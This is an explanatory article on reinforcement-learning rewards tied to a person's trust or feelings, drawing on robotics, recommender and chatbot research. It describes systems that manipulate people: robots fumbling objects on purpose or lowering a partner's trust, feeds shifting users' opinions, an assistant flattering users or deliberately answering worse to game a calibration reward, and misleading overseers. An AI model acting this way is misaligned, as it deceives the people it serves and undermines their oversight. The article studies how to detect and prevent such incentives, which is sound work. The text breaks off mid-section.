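# Training objectives that reward changing a person's trust or feelings

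## What it means to reward a person's trust or feelings

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a computer system learns to act through trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. In a chess program, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Since at least 2018, researchers have also built systems whose reward depends on a person's state of mind, such as how much someone trusts a robot, how excited a player feels during a race, or how pleased a user is with a chatbot. Such a system can change the state of mind that determines its reward, and the easiest way to change it may have little to do with doing the job well.

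### Reward, policy and return

A waiter who lives on tips works under much the same arrangement. Each tip is a reward. The waiter's habits (joke with the regulars, leave couples alone) make up a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The rent depends on the year's total rather than on any one table, and reinforcement learning aims at a similar total, the return:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\gamma^{\,n-1}\,r_n\right]$$

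Here $r_n$ is the reward in round $n$, $N$ is the number of rounds, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, set it to 0.9 for a simulated search-and-rescue robot, so a reward ten rounds away was worth about 35 per cent of the same reward now.

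Because the return is the sum of rewards over time, an action that lowers the immediate reward can still raise the total. Warning a restaurant guest against yesterday's fish may reduce tonight's bill but bring the guest back for years. Flattery may also bring the guest back, and if it does, it raises the total in the same way.

Some systems compute a policy in advance from a model of how the person will respond, rather than learning it by trial and error. Engineers call this planning. The goal is still the largest return, so any mistake about people in the reward also affects the planned policy.

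Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid annotators compare answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the chatbot is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing interest in training on the reactions of ordinary users as well. Reactions such as a thumbs-up are free for the provider and come from the customers it wants to please.

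### The state of mind, the signal and the behaviour

Most engineers who work on trust use John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of it as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. No system directly measures this attitude or a feeling such as pleasure, so a reward based on either needs a measurable stand-in.

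*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) shows that "trust" can refer to several different things. In the study, a robot arm cleared bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table while a person watched and could step in. The person's trust was the hidden state, and it was estimated by averaging four questionnaire answers into a score from 1 to 7. The robot's success depended instead on the person's behaviour, specifically whether they let the arm continue or reached out and took the object away.

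Feelings also differ from their visible signs. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) models a distressed user's emotional condition as a hidden variable and treats what the user types as its visible sign. For a commercial chatbot, the sign may be a click. Williams and colleagues list several reasons a click can fail to reflect the user's real interest, including that people like answers that agree with them and often rate advice before it has had time to go wrong. In every case the reward depends on the sign, so a trick that produces the sign without making the user feel better is rewarded as much as real help.

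The difference between attitude and behaviour also needs care, because researchers often use "trust" for both. Reliance is the behaviour, meaning what a person does with a system's advice or actions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI help and argue that trust scores are a poor guide to whether people rely on the AI appropriately. A person may have to depend on a system they do not trust much, or may trust one highly because it tends to agree with them. A trust questionnaire does not detect what they call over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, or under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice.

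*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports on students who thought aloud while judging answers from human experts and from AI. They trusted the experts more but relied on the AI more. They rated the experts higher as sources of knowledge, but preferred asking the AI for social reasons. Such interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, but they do show that raising trust need not raise use, or vice versa.

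Some engineers deliberately treat trust and reliance as the same thing. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) defines trust as observed reliance on the AI's opinions and measures miscalibration as the reward a team loses by relying at the wrong moments. This is a sensible measure, but a system could do well on it with users who dislike and distrust it and follow its advice anyway, so a result about "trust" in this sense doesn't establish anyone's attitude.

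### Three shapes of reward

Let $t$ be the measured level of trust, or of a feeling, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest reward pays for more of it:

$$r = t$$

A second kind pays for closeness to a target level $t^*$:

$$r = -|t - t^*|$$

The third penalises any change from the level $t_0$ at which the person started:

$$r = -|t - t_0|$$

Suppose a person's trust starts at 0.5, the designer's target is 0.7, and the system can choose among three actions that would leave trust at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

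| Trust after the action | Pay for more | Closeness to 0.7 | No change from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Each column has its highest value in a different row, so the same system with the same abilities would treat the person in three different ways.

Paying for more is the usual choice where the feeling is itself the product. *RLVER* (2025), a method for training chatbots to be empathetic, has a language model play the user and keep a running emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward at the end of the conversation is the final score divided by 100. Guo and colleagues use a subtler version for robots, which pays for gains in trust round by round. If $\Phi$ is a score that rises with trust, the extra reward in each round is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $s$ is the situation before the round and $s'$ the situation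 after it. When these payments enter the return, the middle terms cancel and leave

$$\gamma^{N}\,\Phi(s_{N+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

The starting level of trust is fixed, so the total reward depends only on the level at the end. A robot therefore gains nothing by lowering trust so that it can be rewarded for raising it again.

Some rewards set a target because too much of the state is also bad. Guo and colleagues give a second version of their reward, which rewards the robot when trust moves towards a point $t^*$ and penalises it otherwise. Barthet, Branco and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers*, use a target for excitement. Their program builds racetracks for a video game and predicts how a player's arousal would rise and fall along each track. Its reward is the negative of the distance between that curve and one the designer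 has chosen. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for systems that try to keep trust in line with reliability, computes a similar gap, the person's estimated trust minus the machine's estimated trustworthiness, but uses it as a trigger instead of a reward. When the gap passes a threshold, the user sees a warning and the language model receives a new prompt.

*CRiDiT* takes its target from an estimate of how trustworthy the machine is, which can be right or wrong, while the target in the racing game is a matter of taste. The formula lets a company set $t^*$ higher than its product deserves, so the case for tying the target to the system's real reliability has to come from outside the mathematics.

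The penalty on change comes from work on recommender systems, the programs that choose what a social media or video feed shows. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, apply it to a user's tastes. They measure change indirectly, by asking how much the user would have valued the chosen items under their starting tastes, and add that quantity to the ordinary reward for engagement, meaning how much people use the product. They call the starting point a "very crude" baseline, because people often change their minds for good reasons and would not want a feed that works to prevent it. Their alternative replaces the starting point $t_0$ with an estimate of how the person would have changed if the feed had shown items at random.

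All three formulas share a weakness, because the reward depends on the level $t$ and not on how the person reached it. A robot that raises trust from 0.5 to 0.7 by working well gets the same reward as one that does so by hiding its mistakes. The formula's shape determines only what level of trust the system aims for.

### Direct and indirect rewards

Designers have practical reasons to care about users' trust and feelings. Chen and colleagues saw inexperienced participants stop their robot from moving a wine glass because they feared the glass would break, although the robot could handle every object on the table. Such distrust keeps people from making full use of a capable machine, while too much trust leads them not to intervene when a machine fails. Makers of consumer chatbots also have a commercial reason, since people use a chatbot more when they enjoy it. In emotional support, the purpose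 of the service is to make the user feel better.

A training objective can reward changes in a person's trust or feelings directly or indirectly. A direct reward is based on the mental state itself or a proxy for it. An indirect reward is based on some other result that the mental state helps bring about, such as a cleared table or an hour spent on a feed, so trust or mood is useful to the system only as a means to that result.

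Chen and colleagues simulated a robot rewarded for the team's result and a robot rewarded for maximising trust, in a version of the task where the robot would drop the wine glass nine times in ten and could also fail on purpose. The robot rewarded for the team's result first tested how trusting the person was. If the person seemed too trusting, it deliberately fumbled the bottles so that they would step in before it reached the glass. The robot that maximised trust went for the glass first, when people were most likely to intervene and a failure would reduce trust the least, and then built trust up. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the trust-maximising robot did worse, averaging −1.65 points compared with −1.36 for the other.

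Indirect rewards are not reliably safer than direct ones. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that advises a partner whether to put on protective gear and is rewarded only for the mission. When the robot was designed on the assumption that a distrustful partner would do the opposite of what it advised, its best policy was to lower an already doubtful partner's trust further and then give advice that contradicted its own findings. Adding a direct reward for gaining trust, largest early in the mission, removed most of this behaviour. The manipulation did not arise when the assumption was instead that a distrustful partner would fall back on their own judgement. The result therefore depends on the designers' assumptions about people as well as on the reward.

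Engagement is also an indirect reward, and a far more common one. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

### What counts as manipulation

Guo, Shi and Yang put "manipulate" in quotation marks, which is fair because philosophers and engineers disagree on what the word requires. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger (2023) find four recurring ingredients in the literature: incentive (the system gains by changing the person), intent (it pursues the change rather than causing it by accident), covertness (the person does not see what is going on) and harm. They leave harm out of their own definition, which covers any system that behaves as if it stood to gain from changing someone and meant to do so without their noticing. The words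 "as if" let an investigator judge the system by its conduct without first deciding whether software can intend anything.

Covertness is the most contested of the four among philosophers. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* objects that many clear cases of manipulation are not hidden. Guilt-tripping is a likely example, because the victim often knows what is happening and gives in anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* loosens the condition to influence without a person's "full awareness or understanding", and contrasts such influence with honest argument that leaves people endorsing their new beliefs.

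In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind define manipulation as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They hold that it always does some harm as a process, even when the person ends up no worse off. They note that the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where these cause or are likely to cause "significant harm", so the two tests cover different conduct. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

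Whether the robot that fumbles bottles on purpose is manipulating the person depends on the definition. It is under the definition of Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, because the robot has an incentive to lower the person's trust, acts as if it meant to, and does so without the person knowing. It would probably pass the AI Act's test, since the outcome is an unbroken glass. The person ends up with a false belief about the robot's skill with bottles but a sounder habit around the wine glass, and the robot had no means of simply telling them. A workable definition of manipulation that covers this case and most others is influence that a system has an incentive to exert and that works by covert or deceptive means, or by exploiting a weakness. Judging covertness and harm usually requires evidence about real people, but an engineer can use a formal test to look for the incentive in the design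 before anyone has used the system.

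## When such a reward gives a system a reason to manipulate

The test starts from a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what affects what. The diagrams in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) have three types of node. Decision nodes, usually squares, stand for the system's choices. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, stand for the quantity that training or planning maximises, which for a learning system is the reward. Chance nodes, which are circles, stand for everything else that matters, such as a user's opinions. An arrow into a decision node marks something the system can observe before it chooses, and any other arrow marks a direct effect. The arrows may not form a loop, and none may leave a utility node.

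For a chatbot whose reward is the user's trust, the diagram can be as small as this:

$$\text{answer} \rightarrow \text{trust} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ when it stands to gain from its decision's effect on $X$. "Instrumental" means that $X$ serves as a means to reward. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some decision $d$ for which

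$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d}\mid o\,]\neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U\mid o\,]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward and $o$ is what the system observes before choosing. The term $U_{X_d}$ is the reward in an imagined case where $X$ takes the value that $d$ would have given it, while everything else follows from the decision the policy actually made.

In an invented example, a feed can show a user either a recipe or an angry political post. She clicks on recipes 30 per cent of the time and on the political post 20 per cent of the time, so the recipe is the better choice. But the political post would make her angry, and if she saw the recipe in that mood, her chance of clicking on it would rise to 50 per cent. The feed therefore has a control incentive on her mood. If it shows only one post, it can't exploit this, because the political post earns fewer clicks than the recipe. If it shows two, it can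 show the political post first and then the recipe, which earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 expected clicks, against 0.6 for two recipes.

Nobody needs such numbers to run the test. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision $D$ admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

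The system has no incentive to change $X$ if no path of arrows leads from the decision to $X$, because it cannot change $X$, or if none leads from $X$ to the reward, because changing $X$ would not affect the reward. "Admits" means that at least one set of numbers consistent with the arrows creates the incentive, so a path from the decision through $X$ to the reward shows that the incentive is possible, but not that it exists.

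Rewards for more trust, for a target level of trust and for leaving trust unchanged all put trust on the path from action to reward, so all three can give the system an incentive to influence it. This is unsurprising, since a designer who rewards trust intends the system to affect it. Checking for such a path is more informative when the reward is indirect, because the person's state of mind may lie on a path that the designer hadn't noticed.

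### A feed that earns clicks

Everitt and colleagues' main example of such a path is a recommender that chooses posts and earns reward for clicks. The recommender estimates the user's opinions and picks posts, which may change those opinions. The posts and the changed opinions together determine the clicks. Only the clicks and the changed opinions lie on a path from the decision to the reward, so the recommender has a control incentive on the changed opinions. It has none on the original opinions, which also affect clicks but were formed before it picked the posts. If emotional users click more predictably, for instance, the recommender could raise its click rate with posts that stir up strong emotions.

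The paper's remedy is to reward the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts how many clicks each post would get. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the reward, so the recommender has no control incentive on those opinions. It still gains by choosing posts that the model predicts the user will like.

This works only if the predictions describe the user as she was before the feed influenced her. A model fitted to ordinary click logs would learn from people whose opinions had already been changed by earlier posts, so the reward would again include the effect of those changes. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would receive if the user saw it on its own.

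Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams cannot show how strong an incentive is, and that the engineer has to know which way the arrows run. A more important limit for manipulation is that the path criterion identifies an incentive to influence someone, but not whether the influence is manipulative. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants either comedy or drama, and will watch anything that matches that taste or is addictive. The recommender earns 1 if the user watches, so it can get a perfect score either by always matching the user's taste or by always serving addictive content. The same diagram covers both the helpful policy and the exploitative one.

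Ward and colleagues also offer a way to tell which effects a system intends. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys a neighbour's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended the payment and not the damage to the car. We can test software the same way, by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes. When a user told GPT-4 that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it answered the question about aspirin. By this test, getting help to the user was part of the reason for the first answer. The test helps clarify the requirement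 that a manipulative system act "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, a phrase that Ward and colleagues find imprecise.

### An assistant that is right 60 per cent of the time

Which way a system pushes depends on the shape of the reward and the means available. In an example with invented numbers, an assistant answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and the user's trust $t$ is the share of answers they expect to be right. The assistant can show its record, which brings trust to 0.6, or sound sure of itself, which brings trust to 0.8. The second option is realistic enough, since *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of systems in which people work with AI agents, points out that such agents can produce confidence and warmth independently of demonstrated competence.

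Compare a reward for more trust, a reward for closeness to a fixed target of 0.8, and a reward for a small gap between trust and the assistant's accuracy $a$:

| Action | More trust: $t$ | Target of 0.8: $-\lvert t-0.8\rvert$ | Small gap: $-\lvert t-a\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the record | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Sound sure | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |

The rewards for more trust and for the fixed target give the assistant a reason to sound more certain than it should. Only the reward for a small gap gives it a reason to show the record.

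It does so because the record happens to bring trust to the right number. With a different starting point, the result can reverse. Suppose a bad experience has left the user's trust at 0.4, and the user only half believes the record, so showing it raises trust to 0.5. The gap is then 0.1 and the reward is −0.1. The assistant could do better by giving more wrong answers instead. If its accuracy falls to 0.4 and the user doesn't notice, trust stays at 0.4, the gap closes and the reward is 0. The diagram for this reward has two paths, one through trust and one through accuracy, and the assistant can use either.

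An obvious repair is to pay for accuracy as well, with some weight $w$:

$$r = w\,a - |t-a|$$

Showing the record now gives a reward of $0.6w - 0.1$ and getting worse gives $0.4w$, so sabotage gives the lower reward once $w$ is above 0.5. Another fix is to measure accuracy in advance on a test that the assistant's later answers cannot affect. With $a$ held at 0.6, doing badly leaves a gap of 0.2 and gives a reward of −0.2. However, the measurement goes out of date if users start asking harder questions.

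Neither repair deals with tone. If a slightly more confident manner would raise this wary user's trust from 0.4 to exactly 0.6, it closes the gap, and no choice of $w$ makes the half-believed record earn a higher reward. A reward for calibrated trust is better than one for high trust, but the designer still has to restrict how the assistant may earn that reward.

### When the person's own judgement changes

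So far the formula for the reward has stayed fixed while the person changed. In many real systems the reward comes from the person's own ratings or clicks, and a person whose outlook has changed will rate the same thing differently. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduced a model for this situation, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. A DR-MDP has five parts:

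$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta\rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states of the outside world and $A$ is the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible states of mind, and each state of mind $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. Carroll and colleagues let $\theta$ cover anything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does, including beliefs and emotions. The transition function $T$ gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, so an action can change both.

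The running example is Bob, whose feed can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob scores a round of doing nothing at 10 and a round of conspiracy content at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores doing nothing at −100 and more of the content at 100. A round without the content returns him to his original outlook. Each version of Bob wants his own scores to apply even in rounds when he is the other version, and no policy is best for both.

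To say what the system *should* do, a designer has to choose whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices. One natural candidate, which they call real-time reward, scores each round by the person's state of mind in that round:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_{\theta_n}(s_n, a_n, s_{n+1})$$

This is close to what a recommender trained on long-run clicks maximises, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Leaving Bob alone for $N$ rounds yields a total reward of $10N$. Turning him into a conspiracy theorist yields $-100$ in the first round and $100$ in each later one, for a total of $100N - 200$. Over two rounds, converting him yields 0 and leaving him alone yields 20, so the best policy leaves him alone. Over three rounds, the totals are 100 and 30, so the best policy converts him.

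A defender of real-time reward could answer that, if the numbers are right, Bob is better off converted. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes one can add up satisfaction over time and compare the scores of a person's different selves on one scale, and philosophers dispute both. Bob also could not protect himself by reporting a stronger dislike. If the present Bob may raise his penalty to match the number of rounds, the converted Bob may raise his bonus in return, and the two could go on doing this indefinitely.

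Another candidate, initial reward, scores everything by the state of mind in which the person started:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_{\theta_1}(s_n, a_n, s_{n+1})$$

The predicted-clicks redesign has the same property, because it scores every post by the tastes the user began with. It protects Bob if he isn't a conspiracy theorist at the start. But if he is already one when the system learns his preferences, the policy that earns the most reward keeps him one and pulls him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

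A system that ignores all later changes in preference can still have a reason to cause them, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A man named Derek wants most of all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy, and he does nothing about it until an assistant urges him on. Judged by his original ambition, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him writing. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and scores every round at −10. Achieving his original ambition changed his mind about poetry, although the assistant never aimed to change it.

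The most cautious candidate gives every possible version of the person a veto. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy of doing nothing. A policy $\pi$ is "unambiguously desirable" if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_0)\quad\text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total as judged from the state of mind $\theta$. ParetoUD, the full objective, picks from these policies one that no other can improve on for some version without making it worse for another. It permits influence that all the versions welcome. In Bob's case the unconverted version vetoes every exposure, so the only permitted policy is to do nothing.

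This is how all eight treat a Bob who starts out unconverted, and Derek:

| Objective | Whose judgement scores each round | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person in that round | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him until the last round |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
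| Constrained real-time | The person in that round, with all influence ruled out | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The person in that round, with no look ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Privileged | A version that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward is the most permissive, because it scores outcomes only by the preferences a person ends up with, and the system can change those. Even with a single round, converting Bob earns 100 by his new preferences, while leaving him as he was earns 10. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF as developers usually practise it, since a persuasive answer may already have influenced the annotators by the time they judge it.

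Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are the only entries that leave both men alone whatever the designer prefers, and they do it largely by forbidding action. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the drawback with Diana, who is on her couch, scrolling through bad news. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of it, and would want it again the next time she is tired. Most people would want to treat her case differently from Bob's, but the numbers are exactly the same in both, so a rule that stops the feed from converting Bob to conspiracy theories also stops the trainer from nudging Diana.

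They conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence in some setting or is too cautious to be practical. The examples are tiny and the authors chose the numbers, so the examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The analysis also gives the designer an advantage that no company has, which is complete knowledge of how the person's preferences change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population, and studies how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the shape of the social network and differences between people.

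### How far ahead the system plans

Some researchers have recommended building systems that never look far ahead, and Bob's case might support this, since he was safe over two rounds but not over three. Others have pointed to systems that have an incentive to influence people even when they plan a single step. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two positions by separating three effects of the planning horizon, the number of rounds over which the system adds up reward.

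A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system that plans over five rounds cannot learn a scheme that takes ten. It also allows more time for the gains from influence to outweigh the reward lost in producing it, as with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this second effect for a simple class of cases, in which the person has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average reward per round is higher after the change than the best average available without it, then real-time reward makes influence optimal once the horizon is long enough.

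Discounting has a similar effect to a short horizon. If the rounds go on forever, with discount factor $\gamma$, converting Bob is worth $-100 + 100\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and leaving him alone is worth $10/(1-\gamma)$. Converting him is worth more when $\gamma$ is above 0.55. At 0.9, the discount factor of the simulated search-and-rescue robot, converting him is worth 800 and leaving him alone is worth 100.

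A long horizon can also reduce the incentive to manipulate, because it can take later losses in reward into account. Clickbait gets a click today but leaves the user disillusioned with the feed. A recommender that looks one step ahead serves clickbait every time, while one that plans further can account for the clicks it would lose later and serve proper news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon only helps with harms that eventually lower the reward, which excludes a user's growing dependence on a chatbot if the user keeps returning every day.

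In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep the benefits of foresight without the incentives it creates. Their method trains a system only on the reward for its current step plus an overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be later. They use the path criterion to prove that such a system has control incentives on the present state and rewards but none on later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates incentives on all of them. In three test settings, ordinary training led to schemes that took several steps to increase the reward, and the new method prevented them.

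Applied to a chatbot, this method would remove the reward for building someone's trust now in order to exploit it later. It would still reward flattery that raises the rating of the answer it appears in. The paper lists sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a problem the method cannot solve, and notes that the system can still gain by misleading the overseer about where a step will lead. The overseer also has to predict where a step will lead without calculating the forecast from outcomes. When the researchers calculated it from the outcomes of simulated continuations, the multi-step schemes came back.

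### Scoring actions as if the person had not changed

Shortening the horizon removes all long-run incentives, good ones included. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, had earlier proposed something more selective, which leaves the horizon alone and cuts only the paths that run through the person. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and if deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are their example, and trust would seem to qualify too. The system then earns the reward that its action would have brought if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action:

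$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

Here $a$ is the action under evaluation, $\pi$ is the policy for later steps, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state as it would have been under the default action $\bar a$. The action's effects on everything else count in full.

Suppose an assistant earns reward when users follow its advice, and the share they follow equals their trust times the quality of the advice. Trust starts at 0.6 and quality at 0.7 (these numbers are again invented). More careful research would raise only quality, to 0.9, while flattery would raise only trust, also to 0.9.

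| Action | Ordinary reward | Reward with trust held at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Flatter | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |

Flattery scores highest under the ordinary reward, but not under a path-specific objective, which doesn't count its effect on trust. This method doesn't work when trust itself is the reward, because holding trust fixed at 0.6 gives every action a score of 0.6, and the assistant has nothing to learn from. Path-specific objectives suit indirect rewards, where the person's state of mind is one of several routes to the goal.

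A system trained this way can still respond to the person's real condition. Farquhar and colleagues built a small world in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. The ordinary agent pushes the person in. The path-specific agent scores the short route as if the person were still blocking it, so it expects no reward there and takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short route.

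Working out $Z_{\bar a}$ is difficult because the designer needs a causal model of the person. Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to approximate it. The most principled simulates how the person would have developed under a trusted default policy, such as showing posts at random. A rougher one applies a rule of thumb for how people change by themselves. The roughest treats the person's state as fixed, which is in effect what the predicted-clicks redesign does.

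No experiment can show whether the estimate is right, except for effects within a single step, because the experiment would need a user who had received the flattering answer but trusted the system as much as someone who hadn't. A simulator can run both histories and combine them, but with real people the designer must rely on assumptions. The designer must also decide which parts of a person count as delicate and be able to observe them at least partly, which is hard when the delicate part is a belief.

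Even a perfect calculation would remove only the incentive to manipulate people, and a system could still change them without gaining anything by it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require stability, meaning that a system's unintended side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to be bad. One counterexample can disprove stability, but they know of no way to prove it. They suggest it might fail if the content that most interests a user, given their present view of the world, also radicalises them. In their recommender simulation, users grow fonder of whatever they see, so the method slowed the drift in their tastes but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

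The two main formal approaches define an incentive for influence differently. Carroll and colleagues count one whenever every optimal policy changes how the person develops, compared with doing nothing, whether or not the change helps to earn the reward. Everitt and colleagues count only changes that help to earn it. A feed can pass the path test and still move all its users in the same direction, and it may not matter much to those users whether the change helped to earn the reward.

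Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would regulate the influence itself. They treat alignment as the problem of controlling how people's preferences change over time, and want these changes to be bounded and to be ones people endorse on reflection. They also divide preferences into layers, which run from passing wants through goals and identity to lasting values. These layers offer a starting point for distinguishing Diana's case from Bob's, since her wish to exercise may belong to a deeper layer than her wish to stay on the couch.

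Reflective endorsement has to be measured, though, and Kanwal and Tran themselves review evidence that asking people what they prefer helps to form the preference. People view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. If a developer made endorsement part of the reward, a directed path would run from the system's decision through the user's endorsement to the reward, and the system could have an incentive to control the endorsement as well.

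## Robots that plan around a partner's trust

The table-clearing arm of Chen and colleagues earns points only for what happens to the objects on the table. Trust enters its plan because it affects whether the person lets the arm do the work. The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass, and each outcome has a fixed value:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
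|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arm plans with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for making decisions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The planner keeps a probability for each level and updates it whenever the person steps in or lets the arm continue. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of the task. Chen and colleagues call this model the trust-POMDP.

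To build it, they needed to know how trust changes and how it affects behaviour. They collected usable data from 222 people online, who watched videos of the arm, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose when the arm succeeded and fell when it failed, and people who trusted it more lost more trust after a failure. For behaviour, the researchers fitted this rule:

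$$P(\text{let it continue}) = S\big(b\,r^S + (1-b)\,r^F\big)$$

Here $r^S$ and $r^F$ are the points for success and failure, and $b$ is the person's belief that the arm will succeed, which depends on their trust. The function $S(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability.

The rule explains why the arm starts with the bottles. Someone who gives the arm an even chance of success expects to lose 3 points by letting it take the glass, so they allow it only about 5 per cent of the time. The same person lets it take a bottle 62 per cent of the time, because dropping a bottle loses no points. If a few successes raise $b$ to 0.9, the person lets the arm take the glass 86 per cent of the time. The best plan is therefore to move the bottles first, then the can, then the glass.

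Chen and colleagues compared this plan with a short-sighted one that ignored trust and took the most valuable object first. The arm never failed in either experiment, so every intervention wasted points. Among 201 people who worked with videos of the arm, the trust-planning group stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass. Among 20 people who worked with the real arm, nobody in the trust-planning group stepped in for the can, and the group stepped in 71 per cent less often for the glass. Teams using the trust-based plan scored significantly higher in both experiments.

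Yet trust developed similarly under both plans. The arm did better because it attempted the glass after trust had grown, not because it made people trust it more overall. A simple rule of starting with the easy objects might have worked as well. The evidence that tracking trust helps predict behaviour is also weak. The trust-based model fitted the data only slightly better than one that ignored trust (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), and it had more adjustable parameters.

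### Failing on purpose

The arm fumbled bottles on purpose in a simulation where it drops the glass nine times in ten. If the person lets it try the glass, the expected score is $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times (-9) = -7.8$, so the team does much better if the person steps in. When the arm could not fail on purpose, its best plan was to start with the glass, because people trust it least at the beginning and are more likely to step in.

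Chen and colleagues then let the arm fail on purpose and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The arm tested the person's trust by reaching for the can, and deliberately failed to move the bottles only if the person let it continue.

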